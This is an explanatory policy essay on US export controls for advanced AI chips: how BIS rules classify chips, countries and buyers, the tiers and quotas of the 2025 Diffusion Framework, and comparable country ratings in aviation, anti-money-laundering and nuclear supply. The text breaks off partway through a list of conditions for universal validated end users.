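# Conditioning AI chip exports on the importing country's regulatory standing

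## How US export rules sort countries, companies and chips

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules that limit who abroad may have these chips. China is the main target. BIS justified the controls in October 2023 by saying that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it overtake the United States and its allies militarily (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

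With most other countries, the concern is diversion, in which exported chips, or the use of them, pass to someone who is not allowed to have them. A server shipped to Malaysia can be sent on to Shenzhen, or it can stay in Malaysia and run computations for a Chinese company over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot watch every warehouse, so it has an interest in how well the importing country's own government monitors the chips. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Framework) put countries in three tiers, but four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Agreements with individual governments followed, and then a new licensing rule on 19 November 2026. A separate proposal would reward countries with chips if they pass an international audit of their AI oversight. All of these build on, or would have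 to fit into, the ordinary process for making export decisions.

### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under US rules

A state can usually control only what leaves its own territory, but the United States claims wider control. According to *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing, Entity List*, on the legal-news site Mondaq, US rules cover goods of US origin, goods leaving the United States, foreign goods with more than a minimum share of US content (generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for places under sanctions), and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment.

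The last ground covers AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip can be a direct product if it derives from US technology or software on a stated list, or if it is made in a plant that itself derives from such technology, in whole or in a major component. BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component. Nvidia's chips easily qualify because Nvidia designs them in California with American software, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on lines full of American machines.

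Hardly any competing chipmaker falls outside US export rules. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), observed that most advanced chips still depend on some US software or technology. That dependence lets the United States set terms for other countries, but it would weaken if a supply chain free of US technology could make comparable chips. The firm added that BIS had arguably extended its jurisdiction far faster than its ability to enforce it outside the United States. This gap seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because it explains why the conduct of foreign governments matters to BIS.

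Before 2025, the direct-product rule for AI chips covered only listed destinations and certain companies. The Diffusion Framework extended the rule worldwide. BIS removed most of the framework in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A chip that falls under US rules does not automatically need a licence, and the exporter has to work through four further steps.

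### Step one: is the chip on the control list?

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods in which each class has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, with some related products under codes that end in ".z". What puts a chip on the list is mainly its computing power, which BIS measures as total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to the list define it this way:

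TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This counts as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers, commonly 8 or 16 bits.

Nvidia rates the large-server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. BIS does not count the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips zeros. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which a chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry.

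A second test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise match the restricted chips with a larger number of smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). At the same time, BIS dropped a test of how fast chips exchange data. A range of less powerful chips falls under 3A090.b, which has lighter rules.

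BIS measures a whole data centre by its aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips. A million aggregate TPP is about 63 H100s. The 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule is therefore about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that the news site TechCrunch calculated, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The conversion is rough because TPP leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how useful a cluster is. It also becomes outdated quickly as chips improve. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only about 330 of them reach 12 million.

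### Step two: does the destination or the buyer need a licence?

BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, which are lists in the regulations that determine which licence requirements and exceptions apply. A country can be in several groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. A:5 contains the most favoured partners, and A:6 contains a second, smaller set of trusted destinations. Since November 2023, exporting AI chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 has required a licence unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6.

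The groups are older than the controls on AI chips, and this has odd results. Cyprus was under a US arms embargo in 2023 and so in D:5, but it was in A:6 too and needed no licence. The United Arab Emirates did need one, because it was in the missile-technology group. BIS can also name countries singly. It did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, which brought in five more destinations. (In that document "SI", for "Super Intelligence", replaces "AI", under an executive order.)

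If the rules looked only at destination, a company in Shanghai could avoid them by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country where no licence is needed. BIS prevents this with what may be called the headquarters rule. If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the chips need a licence wherever in the world the buyer operates. Sales to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore need a licence, whatever Malaysia's own status.

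The headquarters rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but BIS later moved part of it elsewhere in the regulations through the Diffusion Framework. When BIS then declined to enforce the Framework, exporters could not tell whether the headquarters rule had lapsed too. BIS clarified only on 31 May 2026 that the rule still applied, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

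The meaning of "for" such a company is still disputed. In November 2026 BIS stated that the word had always covered more than delivery. By BIS's reading, the rule also applies when a Chinese company pays for the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), noted that BIS also told companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

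### Steps three and four: exceptions and the review of applications

A licence exception lets companies export without applying for a licence if they meet stated conditions. Two exceptions cover AI chips. Notified Advanced Computing applies to China and other D:5 destinations and requires the exporter to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance. Advanced Computing Authorized applies to the other destinations that need a licence. Both exclude 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centres, so neither helps much with the chips that matter most here. The headquarters rule also limits exceptions. In April 2024, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) clarified that those limits apply to companies from D:5 countries and Macau wherever they are.

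If no exception covers the export, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS decides the application under its review policy, or stated default, for that kind of case. The policy is a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement can be a formality or close to a ban. The table shows how the October 2023 rule would have applied to an order for H100s.

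| Buyer | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| German company, in Germany | No | None |
| Saudi company, in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, in Malaysia | Yes, by the headquarters rule | No presumption of approval |
| Chinese company, in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but removed no destination from the list of those that need a licence. Case-by-case review gives officials the most room to consider an importing government's actions, but it also makes their decisions the hardest for outsiders to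 predict.

### The position at the end of 2024

BIS had built these controls in stages. Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered China, and BIS soon added Macau, a Special Administrative Region of China, because of the risk of diversion. A year later it extended the licence requirement to the Country Groups described above, which included 45 destinations, counting Macau, according to a list published by Mondaq. BIS would presume denial for 23 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. It would presume approval for the other 22, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, unless the buyer belonged to a company from one of the 23. Exports to most countries, including Brazil and Poland, needed no licence. Because BIS sorted countries by existing lists, a government that tightened its customs checks remained under the same rules unless BIS moved it to another group.

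In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user scheme to data centres. Under the scheme, BIS approved companies in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Gibson Dunn, the aim was to ease supply to users in destinations that raised no national security or foreign policy concerns. A data centre in the Gulf, for example, could now get chips more easily by taking its own precautions. BIS soon split the scheme in two under the Diffusion Framework, and abolished it in November 2026.

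### Three kinds of regulatory standing

Regulatory standing is how an exporting state or an international body rates a country's laws and their enforcement. People use the idea for three things, one of which is not strictly about a country.

Export-control standing is a rating of a country's ability and will to stop controlled chips reaching prohibited users. For example, under the November 2026 rule, BIS considers how effective the destination's export-control regime is and how its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement when it reviews applications for the five newly named countries, as Asianet Newsable reported in *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

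Facility security standing applies to a single data centre or company and covers its physical, cyber and personnel security and its checks on customers. One of the two validated end user schemes in the Diffusion Framework depended on this standing. Gibson Dunn counted more than two pages of small print in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, setting out requirements on ownership, site security, supply chains, staff and acceptable use, supported by documents, audits and reports.

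AI oversight standing is a rating of how well a country regulates the development and use of AI within its borders. Jurisdictional certification would measure this standing. For example, an international body could examine whether a country's regulator can inspect an AI developer and order it to change a model, and certify the country if it can. The US export controls of 2022 to 2024 did not sort countries by AI oversight standing.

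A good rating on one measure is poor evidence of a good rating on another. A well-guarded data centre may be in a trading hub with excellent customs officers but no AI law, or in a country with a strict AI law but no legal power to stop the re-export of a server.

Alliance and investment are separate from regulatory standing, though the same announcement often covers all three. When BIS moved the United Arab Emirates to Country Group A:5 in July 2026, it cited both the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion, according to Mondaq. Only the second reason concerns standing, and a commitment is weaker evidence than a record of seizures and prosecutions would be. Investment is weaker evidence still, because a government can promise billions for American data centres without hiring one more export inspector. If that promise wins it chips,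 its neighbours will conclude that they can get chips by investing instead of improving enforcement.

### Four questions for every rule

The same four questions apply to each rule and agreement below: who rated the country or company, what did they rate it for, what evidence did they use, and what did a good rating bring?

The October 2023 country list grouped countries by arms embargoes, missile concerns and general national security worries, so a country's group was only loosely related to how it handled AI chips. The US government did the sorting alone, using lists it already had. Exports to well-placed countries needed no licence, and licence applications for countries in the middle had a presumption of approval.

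The data-centre scheme of October 2024 involved more assessment. BIS and other US agencies examined a company's security, starting with the company's own submission, and approved companies could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Only companies, not their host countries, could earn this approval.

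## Earlier cases in aviation, finance and nuclear supply

Governments were rating one another's regulators long before anyone suggested doing so for AI chip exports. In aviation, a poor rating prevents a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States, and in finance it reduces the foreign capital a country receives. In nuclear supply, exporting governments check whether a country admits international inspectors to all its nuclear sites. The aviation and finance ratings are the closest precedents for rating a country's AI oversight, because assessors examine the government's laws, staff and enforcement rather than the merits of any one company.

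### How the United States rates aviation regulators

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN agency that sets safety standards. Each government is supposed to enforce those standards on its own airlines. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has checked whether the home governments of airlines flying to the United States enforce them.

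According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the check covers eight "critical elements": the country's aviation law, its detailed regulations, the structure of its aviation authority, the training of technical staff, the guidance they work from, licensing and certification, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety concerns. An FAA team of inspectors and a lawyer typically spends a week in the country and goes through a published checklist with local officials. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the team also examines a sample of records. It may visit an airline, but only to see how the airline and its regulator deal with each other.

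A country that meets the ICAO standards on all eight elements gets Category 1. A country that fails any element gets Category 2, though its aviation authority first has a chance to show what it has corrected since the visit. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US services but may not expand them or start new ones. The rating does not affect their domestic flights or flights to third countries.

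The FAA removed Mexico's Category 1 rating on 25 May 2021 and barred US airlines from selling tickets under their own flight codes on Mexican aircraft, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Delta therefore had to take its code off Aeromexico flights, although Aeromexico could leave its own code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). So the penalty fell partly on an American company, which had its own reasons to want the Mexican regulator to improve. FAA experts visited several times to help, and Mexico regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). An earlier Mexican downgrade, around 2010, lasted only about four months, according to the business-aviation association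 NBAA.

### Thailand's two ratings

ICAO also audits governments itself, including Thailand's. Its gravest finding is a "significant safety concern", which it marks with a red flag on its website. The flag means that the state is not providing enough oversight, as ICAO explained in JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015). It does not necessarily mean that any airline or airport is unsafe. Thai Airways protested that its own safety was of the highest standard, which may well have been true, but the audit concerned the government's oversight rather than the airline's safety.

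ICAO warned Thailand in March 2015, gave it 90 days, and flagged the country on 18 June. The FAA did its own reassessment in July and downgraded Thailand to Category 2 that December because of a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The downgrade had little effect on Thailand at first. Thai Airways had already dropped its last US route in late October, as ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* noted, so the airline had no US service left to freeze.

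Thailand took much longer to regain its standing with the FAA than with ICAO. In September 2017, ICAO auditors spent a week checking Thailand's corrections to 33 findings, mainly about how it certified airlines. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October, according to *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017) by the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). The FAA did not restore Category 1 until 22 April 2025. Its reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025).

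Although both apply ICAO's standards, Thailand went seven and a half years with no red flag from ICAO and a failing grade from the FAA. The results could differ because ICAO flags only the most serious failures, while the FAA's Category 1 requires a pass on every element. When ICAO lifted the flag, CAAT acknowledged that it still had to correct other findings from the January 2015 audit. Thailand may also have contributed to the delay, since a Category 2 country can ask for a reassessment when it thinks it is ready, and a country with no flights to the United States has little reason to hurry.

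In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA explained how it uses ICAO's work. At least once a year, it runs a risk analysis to decide which Category 1 countries to reassess. The analysis covers bad ICAO audit results, ramp inspections, complaints, inquiries from Congress and the time since the last visit. The FAA considers ICAO audit information more than two years old to be of limited value. It may use reliable outside information to supplement or even replace its own visit. An ICAO finding can therefore prompt an American downgrade, and might in principle supply all the evidence for one, but the FAA makes the decision.

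The FAA believes that the threat of a Category 2 rating improves oversight. Its first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it examined, whereas by 2022 it rated 90 per cent of the countries on its list Category 1. Both figures come from the FAA itself, which runs the programme. The FAA now assesses a country only after one of its airlines applies for US service or a codeshare, and since 2013 it has removed inactive countries from the list, so some of the improvement could come from weaker countries leaving. Mexico's recovery, in which FAA experts helped fix named failings, is better evidence that the rating changes what a regulator does, though it is only one case.

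### How the FATF grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It grades countries on technical compliance, meaning whether they have the laws and powers it recommends, and on effectiveness, meaning whether those laws work. A country that makes money laundering a serious crime but never prosecutes anyone for it would do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

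*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a slow assessment process. FATF sets the timetable at least six months before the visit, and the country has to submit evidence about both its laws and their results. A team of about five experts from member countries, including legal, financial and law-enforcement specialists, then spends around ten working days in the country. At least 27 weeks of drafting, outside review and argument with the country follow. Finally, the plenary, the meeting of FATF's members, settles the wording of the report. In the round of evaluations that began in late 2025, FATF gives more weight to effectiveness than before.

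Assessors of a country's export controls could likewise look separately at whether it bans the re-export of AI chips and whether it has a record of enforcing that ban. A government cannot build an enforcement record in the month before an inspection.

FATF publishes two lists of countries three times a year. The grey list contains countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to work with FATF to fix them. The blacklist contains countries that are not cooperating, and FATF calls on other governments to take countermeasures against them. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries, including Pakistan, Panama and Morocco, and the blacklist had only Iran and North Korea.

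Any harm from grey-listing comes from banks and investors, because the listing itself places no formal restriction on transactions. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, many banks keep country-risk tables inside automated screening systems and update them when FATF publishes its list. A payment that used to go through automatically may then need a manual check. Some banks decide that customers in the country are no longer worth the cost and close their accounts.

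### What grey-listing costs a country

The best-known estimate of the damage is from the International Monetary Fund. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, that is a fall of $1.9 billion per quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by around 3 per cent of GDP.

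The difficulty in making such an estimate is that countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that put investors off. Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. They estimated an equation of this form:

inflow = α × listed + β × controls + country effect + error

"Listed" equals 1 from three quarters before the FATF announcement to three quarters after it, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of interest, α, is the change in inflows associated with listing after accounting for the other terms. The controls include credit ratings, exchange rates, growth forecasts and US interest rates. Counting variations and combinations, there were 2,842 candidate controls, far too many for an ordinary regression.

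To choose among them the economists used a technique called double-selection lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, so that variables which add little to the fit drop out. It minimises:

average squared error + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

In lasso, a larger λ removes more variables. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then put every variable selected in either run into an ordinary regression. The second run is meant to catch factors that make a country likely to be listed and that might deter investors even without a listing.

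The estimated fall is 4.8 per cent of GDP when the window covers one quarter on each side of the announcement, and 8.2 per cent when it covers four. Listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of observations, so a few dramatic cases could affect the estimate a good deal. Several earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found small effects or none.

Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect. They applied the same technique, among others, to 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point, and estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden jump in the quarter when FATF published its decision, since slower-moving economic problems should not produce one, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For the same country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, these estimates range from about $300 million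 to $650 million a quarter.

I would trust the smaller figures more, if only because they rest on more listings and on two methods that roughly agree.

Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates also have a weakness, because the effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero until they add economic controls. Both papers find an effect in the same direction, though, and even 1 or 2 per cent of GDP is a large loss from a list with no legal force.

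When FATF takes a country off the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows return, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. This matters for anyone who wants to use access as a reward, because a government that does everything FATF asks may still be worse off than before its listing. Lagarda and Verastegui also note that their results concern financial flows and do not show that money laundering fell, so a rating can put a government under heavy pressure without anyone knowing whether the pressure achieves its purpose.

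An advisory list is also unlikely to work as well for chips. Banks avoid grey-listed countries because they fear regulators at home and the cost of extra checks. A chip exporter gains from every sale and would probably ignore a poor rating unless it raised the exporter's own legal risk.

### Nuclear supply and the exemption for India

Nuclear exporters impose a stricter condition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred most US nuclear exports to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless they accepted international safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which exporting governments agree on common guidelines, adopted much the same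 condition.

It is important that inspections cover all of a country's nuclear activities. If inspectors see only the reactor that a foreign supplier built, the government can run a secret one elsewhere. Even without a secret reactor, importing fuel for power stations lets a country save its own uranium for bombs. Similarly, a company that imports new chips for approved work can move its older ones to unapproved work.

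India could not meet the condition. It had tested a nuclear device in 1974, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors. But the United States wanted to trade with it. In December 2006 Congress passed a law to make that possible, and the two governments finished negotiating an agreement in July 2007, according to a US government fact sheet in Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted an exemption by consensus, based on an American draft, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

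The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) sets out the terms. India had agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest and put the civilian ones under safeguards, which the IAEA's board had approved on 1 August. It had also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, not to pass enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it, and to run an effective export control system. In return, suppliers could sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities despite the general rule.

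India's export-control standing was thus part of the bargain, but the statement does not name anyone to inspect those controls. It also does not say that exports will stop if India breaks a promise. If a supplier thinks circumstances require it, the governments are to meet and consult.

In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), India's prime minister welcomed the decision as recognition of India's record on non-proliferation. The Arms Control Association opposed it, and its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), issued on the day of the decision, called it a "nonproliferation disaster" and predicted that it would do harm for decades. The critics had a point about incentives, because other countries had given up the option of nuclear weapons and opened all their sites to inspection to get the same trade, while India got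 it after opening only some.

The exemption did not settle India's access to nuclear technology either. In August 2011 its foreign minister insisted in parliament that suppliers honour the 2008 terms in full, amid concern that they might deny India enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011). The 2008 statement had left such sensitive exports under separate restrictions, so India's claim to them was weaker than the minister suggested.

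### Whether an audit result binds the supplier

The regimes above include both binding and advisory audit results. Whoever controls access must act on a binding result, but may consider an advisory one and then decide as they like.

| Finding | Who controls access | Is the finding binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit of a country's aviation oversight | FAA | No, it is one input among several |
| FAA rating of Category 2 | US Department of Transportation | Yes, in practice: no new US services |
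| FATF grey-listing | Foreign banks and investors | No, but many act on it |
| No IAEA safeguards on some nuclear activities | Governments in the NSG | Yes, unless they agree an exemption |

Advisory findings seem to work better as warnings than as rewards. ICAO raised a red flag over Thailand less than six months before the United States downgraded it, but Thailand did not regain Category 1 when the flag was removed. Banks also pull out of a grey-listed country faster than they return. Two cases do not prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a cautious supplier risks less by acting on an auditor's bad news than by acting on good news. A government deciding whether to spend money on a better regulator will want to know what it would gain by passing an audit, and it cannot know that if the audit is only advisory.

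A binding result can, which is the main argument for one. It also makes it harder for the supplier to withhold access over an unrelated trade dispute. The argument against is that the supplier gives up part of a security decision. The United States might know from secret intelligence that a certified country is letting chips through to China, and would not want to approve exports based on the previous year's inspection. Binding results also give governments more reason to lobby the auditor. FATF is already exposed to such lobbying because its member governments have the final say on each report.

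The FAA's practice lies in between. The agency makes the decision itself, but it applies published international standards, gives the country written findings and lets it respond. In 2025, Thai officials had a list of 36 problems and knew that correcting them would restore the country's rating. The proposed certification body for AI, which copies these models, could offer something similar if the United States promised to base any refusal on a stated failing.

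Even a binding condition lasts only as long as the suppliers want to keep it. The United States had to persuade every other government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India. The US Bureau of Industry and Security needs no such consent to change its chip rules, so an importing country that wanted a firm promise of chips would need an act of Congress or a treaty.

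## The January 2025 Diffusion Framework and how its tiers worked

BIS published the Diffusion Framework in the final days of the Biden administration. Exporters would need a licence to send an H100 to any country, including the many where they had not needed one before. The framework exempted the closest US partners, gave most other countries a quota, and kept the near-ban on China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

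Exporters never had to comply with the tiers. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require compliance until 15 May, and before then it announced that its officials would not enforce the rule. Companies could use some of the new exceptions and authorisations straight away, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule stayed in the regulations after that announcement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

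### Which countries were in each tier

BIS listed its favoured destinations in a supplement, sought to exclude Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, and applied separate terms to everywhere else. Lawyers called these three groups tiers, but the word does not appear in the regulatory text, which is archived online as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The third-tier countries in the table are those that Gibson Dunn named in January 2025.

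| Tier | Members | Terms for chips like the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence needed if the buyer's parent company is also from the first tier |
| Middle | All other countries | Licence needed, with a presumption of approval up to a quota |
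| Third | China (including Hong Kong), Macau, Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

Gibson Dunn's list leaves out Nicaragua, which probably belongs on it, because BIS appears to have moved that country into D:5 in 2024.

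The middle tier included countries as different as Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the Gulf states. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, so Poland, Portugal and Greece had the same terms as Kazakhstan. Cyprus, which had needed no licence before, received even worse terms.

Little would have changed for buyers in the first tier. A German company, for example, could use a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, after signing a single certificate. In it, the company promised not to pass the chips to companies outside the first tier without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP (the US measure of computing power), or about 16,000 H100s.

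The exception covered a data centre in a first-tier country only if the buyer's ultimate parent was also from the first tier, so a Singaporean company could not use it for its data centre in Frankfurt.

### Small orders

Middle-tier buyers could import small numbers of chips without a license under the Low Processing Performance exception, which covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a customs filing notice to exporters, that amount is well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. Chips imported under the exception did not count against the importing country's quota, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

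BIS tried to stop buyers from splitting a large order into small ones. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, whichever exporters and intermediaries it used, so all of a group's subsidiaries shared one allowance. Buyers could not use the exception through distributors or for chips already in the country.

The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its annual allowance, and to report when it did reach that allowance. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

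This exception depended heavily on the buyer's honesty. Someone who set up twenty apparently unrelated companies could in principle have bought 34,000 H100s a year without a licence, so BIS would have had to find out who really owned each buyer.

### Country quotas

For larger orders, the exporter could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s. This quota, which BIS called the country allocation, had to last until the end of 2027.

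Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would apply a "policy of denial". It planned to show on its website how much of each quota it had licensed.

Every middle-tier country had the same quota, regardless of its population or how well its government controlled exports. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could get no more chips by this route than Malta.

Applicants had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Both rules made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's quota for chips it might never buy.

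A government that gave assurances to the United States could have its country's quota increased by up to 100 per cent, to a maximum of 1,580 million TPP, or about 99,800 H100s. BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule. The rule also did not specify what a government had to promise, or how large an increase it would get in return.

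### National validated end users

A company could get far more chips by becoming a national validated end user. This approval replaced individual licences for the company's data centres, but the company needed a separate approval for each country. Companies from anywhere outside the third tier could apply.

The caps in AGORA's copy are in TPP and are all multiples of 15,825. That is almost exactly the TPP of one H100, so BIS evidently chose round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP.

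| Period | Cap per company in each country, million TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
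| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are cumulative totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter. A company that bought newer chips would get fewer of them, only about 141,000 of Nvidia's B200s under the 2027 cap. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the caps about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

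Chips that approved companies bought under their caps did not count towards the country's quota, and BIS set no limit on how many companies it could approve in one country. With three approved companies, a middle-tier country could have had 960,000 H100s' worth of chips by 2027, nearly twenty times its basic quota. A government that wanted a large AI industry would therefore have gained much more from getting its companies approved than from doubling its quota.

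The rule was unclear about whether a government had to act before a company could become a validated end user. In one place, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where the company wanted to operate. Its guidelines for validated end users, however, made a company from the middle tier eligible only if its own government had an arrangement with the United States. These would be two different governments if, for example, a Polish company were building in Kenya. A cautious company would have assumed that it needed an arrangement, because BIS could revoke its status if either government ended one.

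### Universal validated end users

Only companies from the first tier could become universal validated end users. This status was meant for operators with data centres in many countries, such as the large American cloud companies. A single approval covered data centres anywhere outside the third tier, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. The operator had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre, and 60 days before moving them between countries.

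In return, the operator had to keep most of its computing power in favoured countries:

- It could have no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the first tier.
- It could have no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.
- If it was American, it had to keep at least half in the United States.

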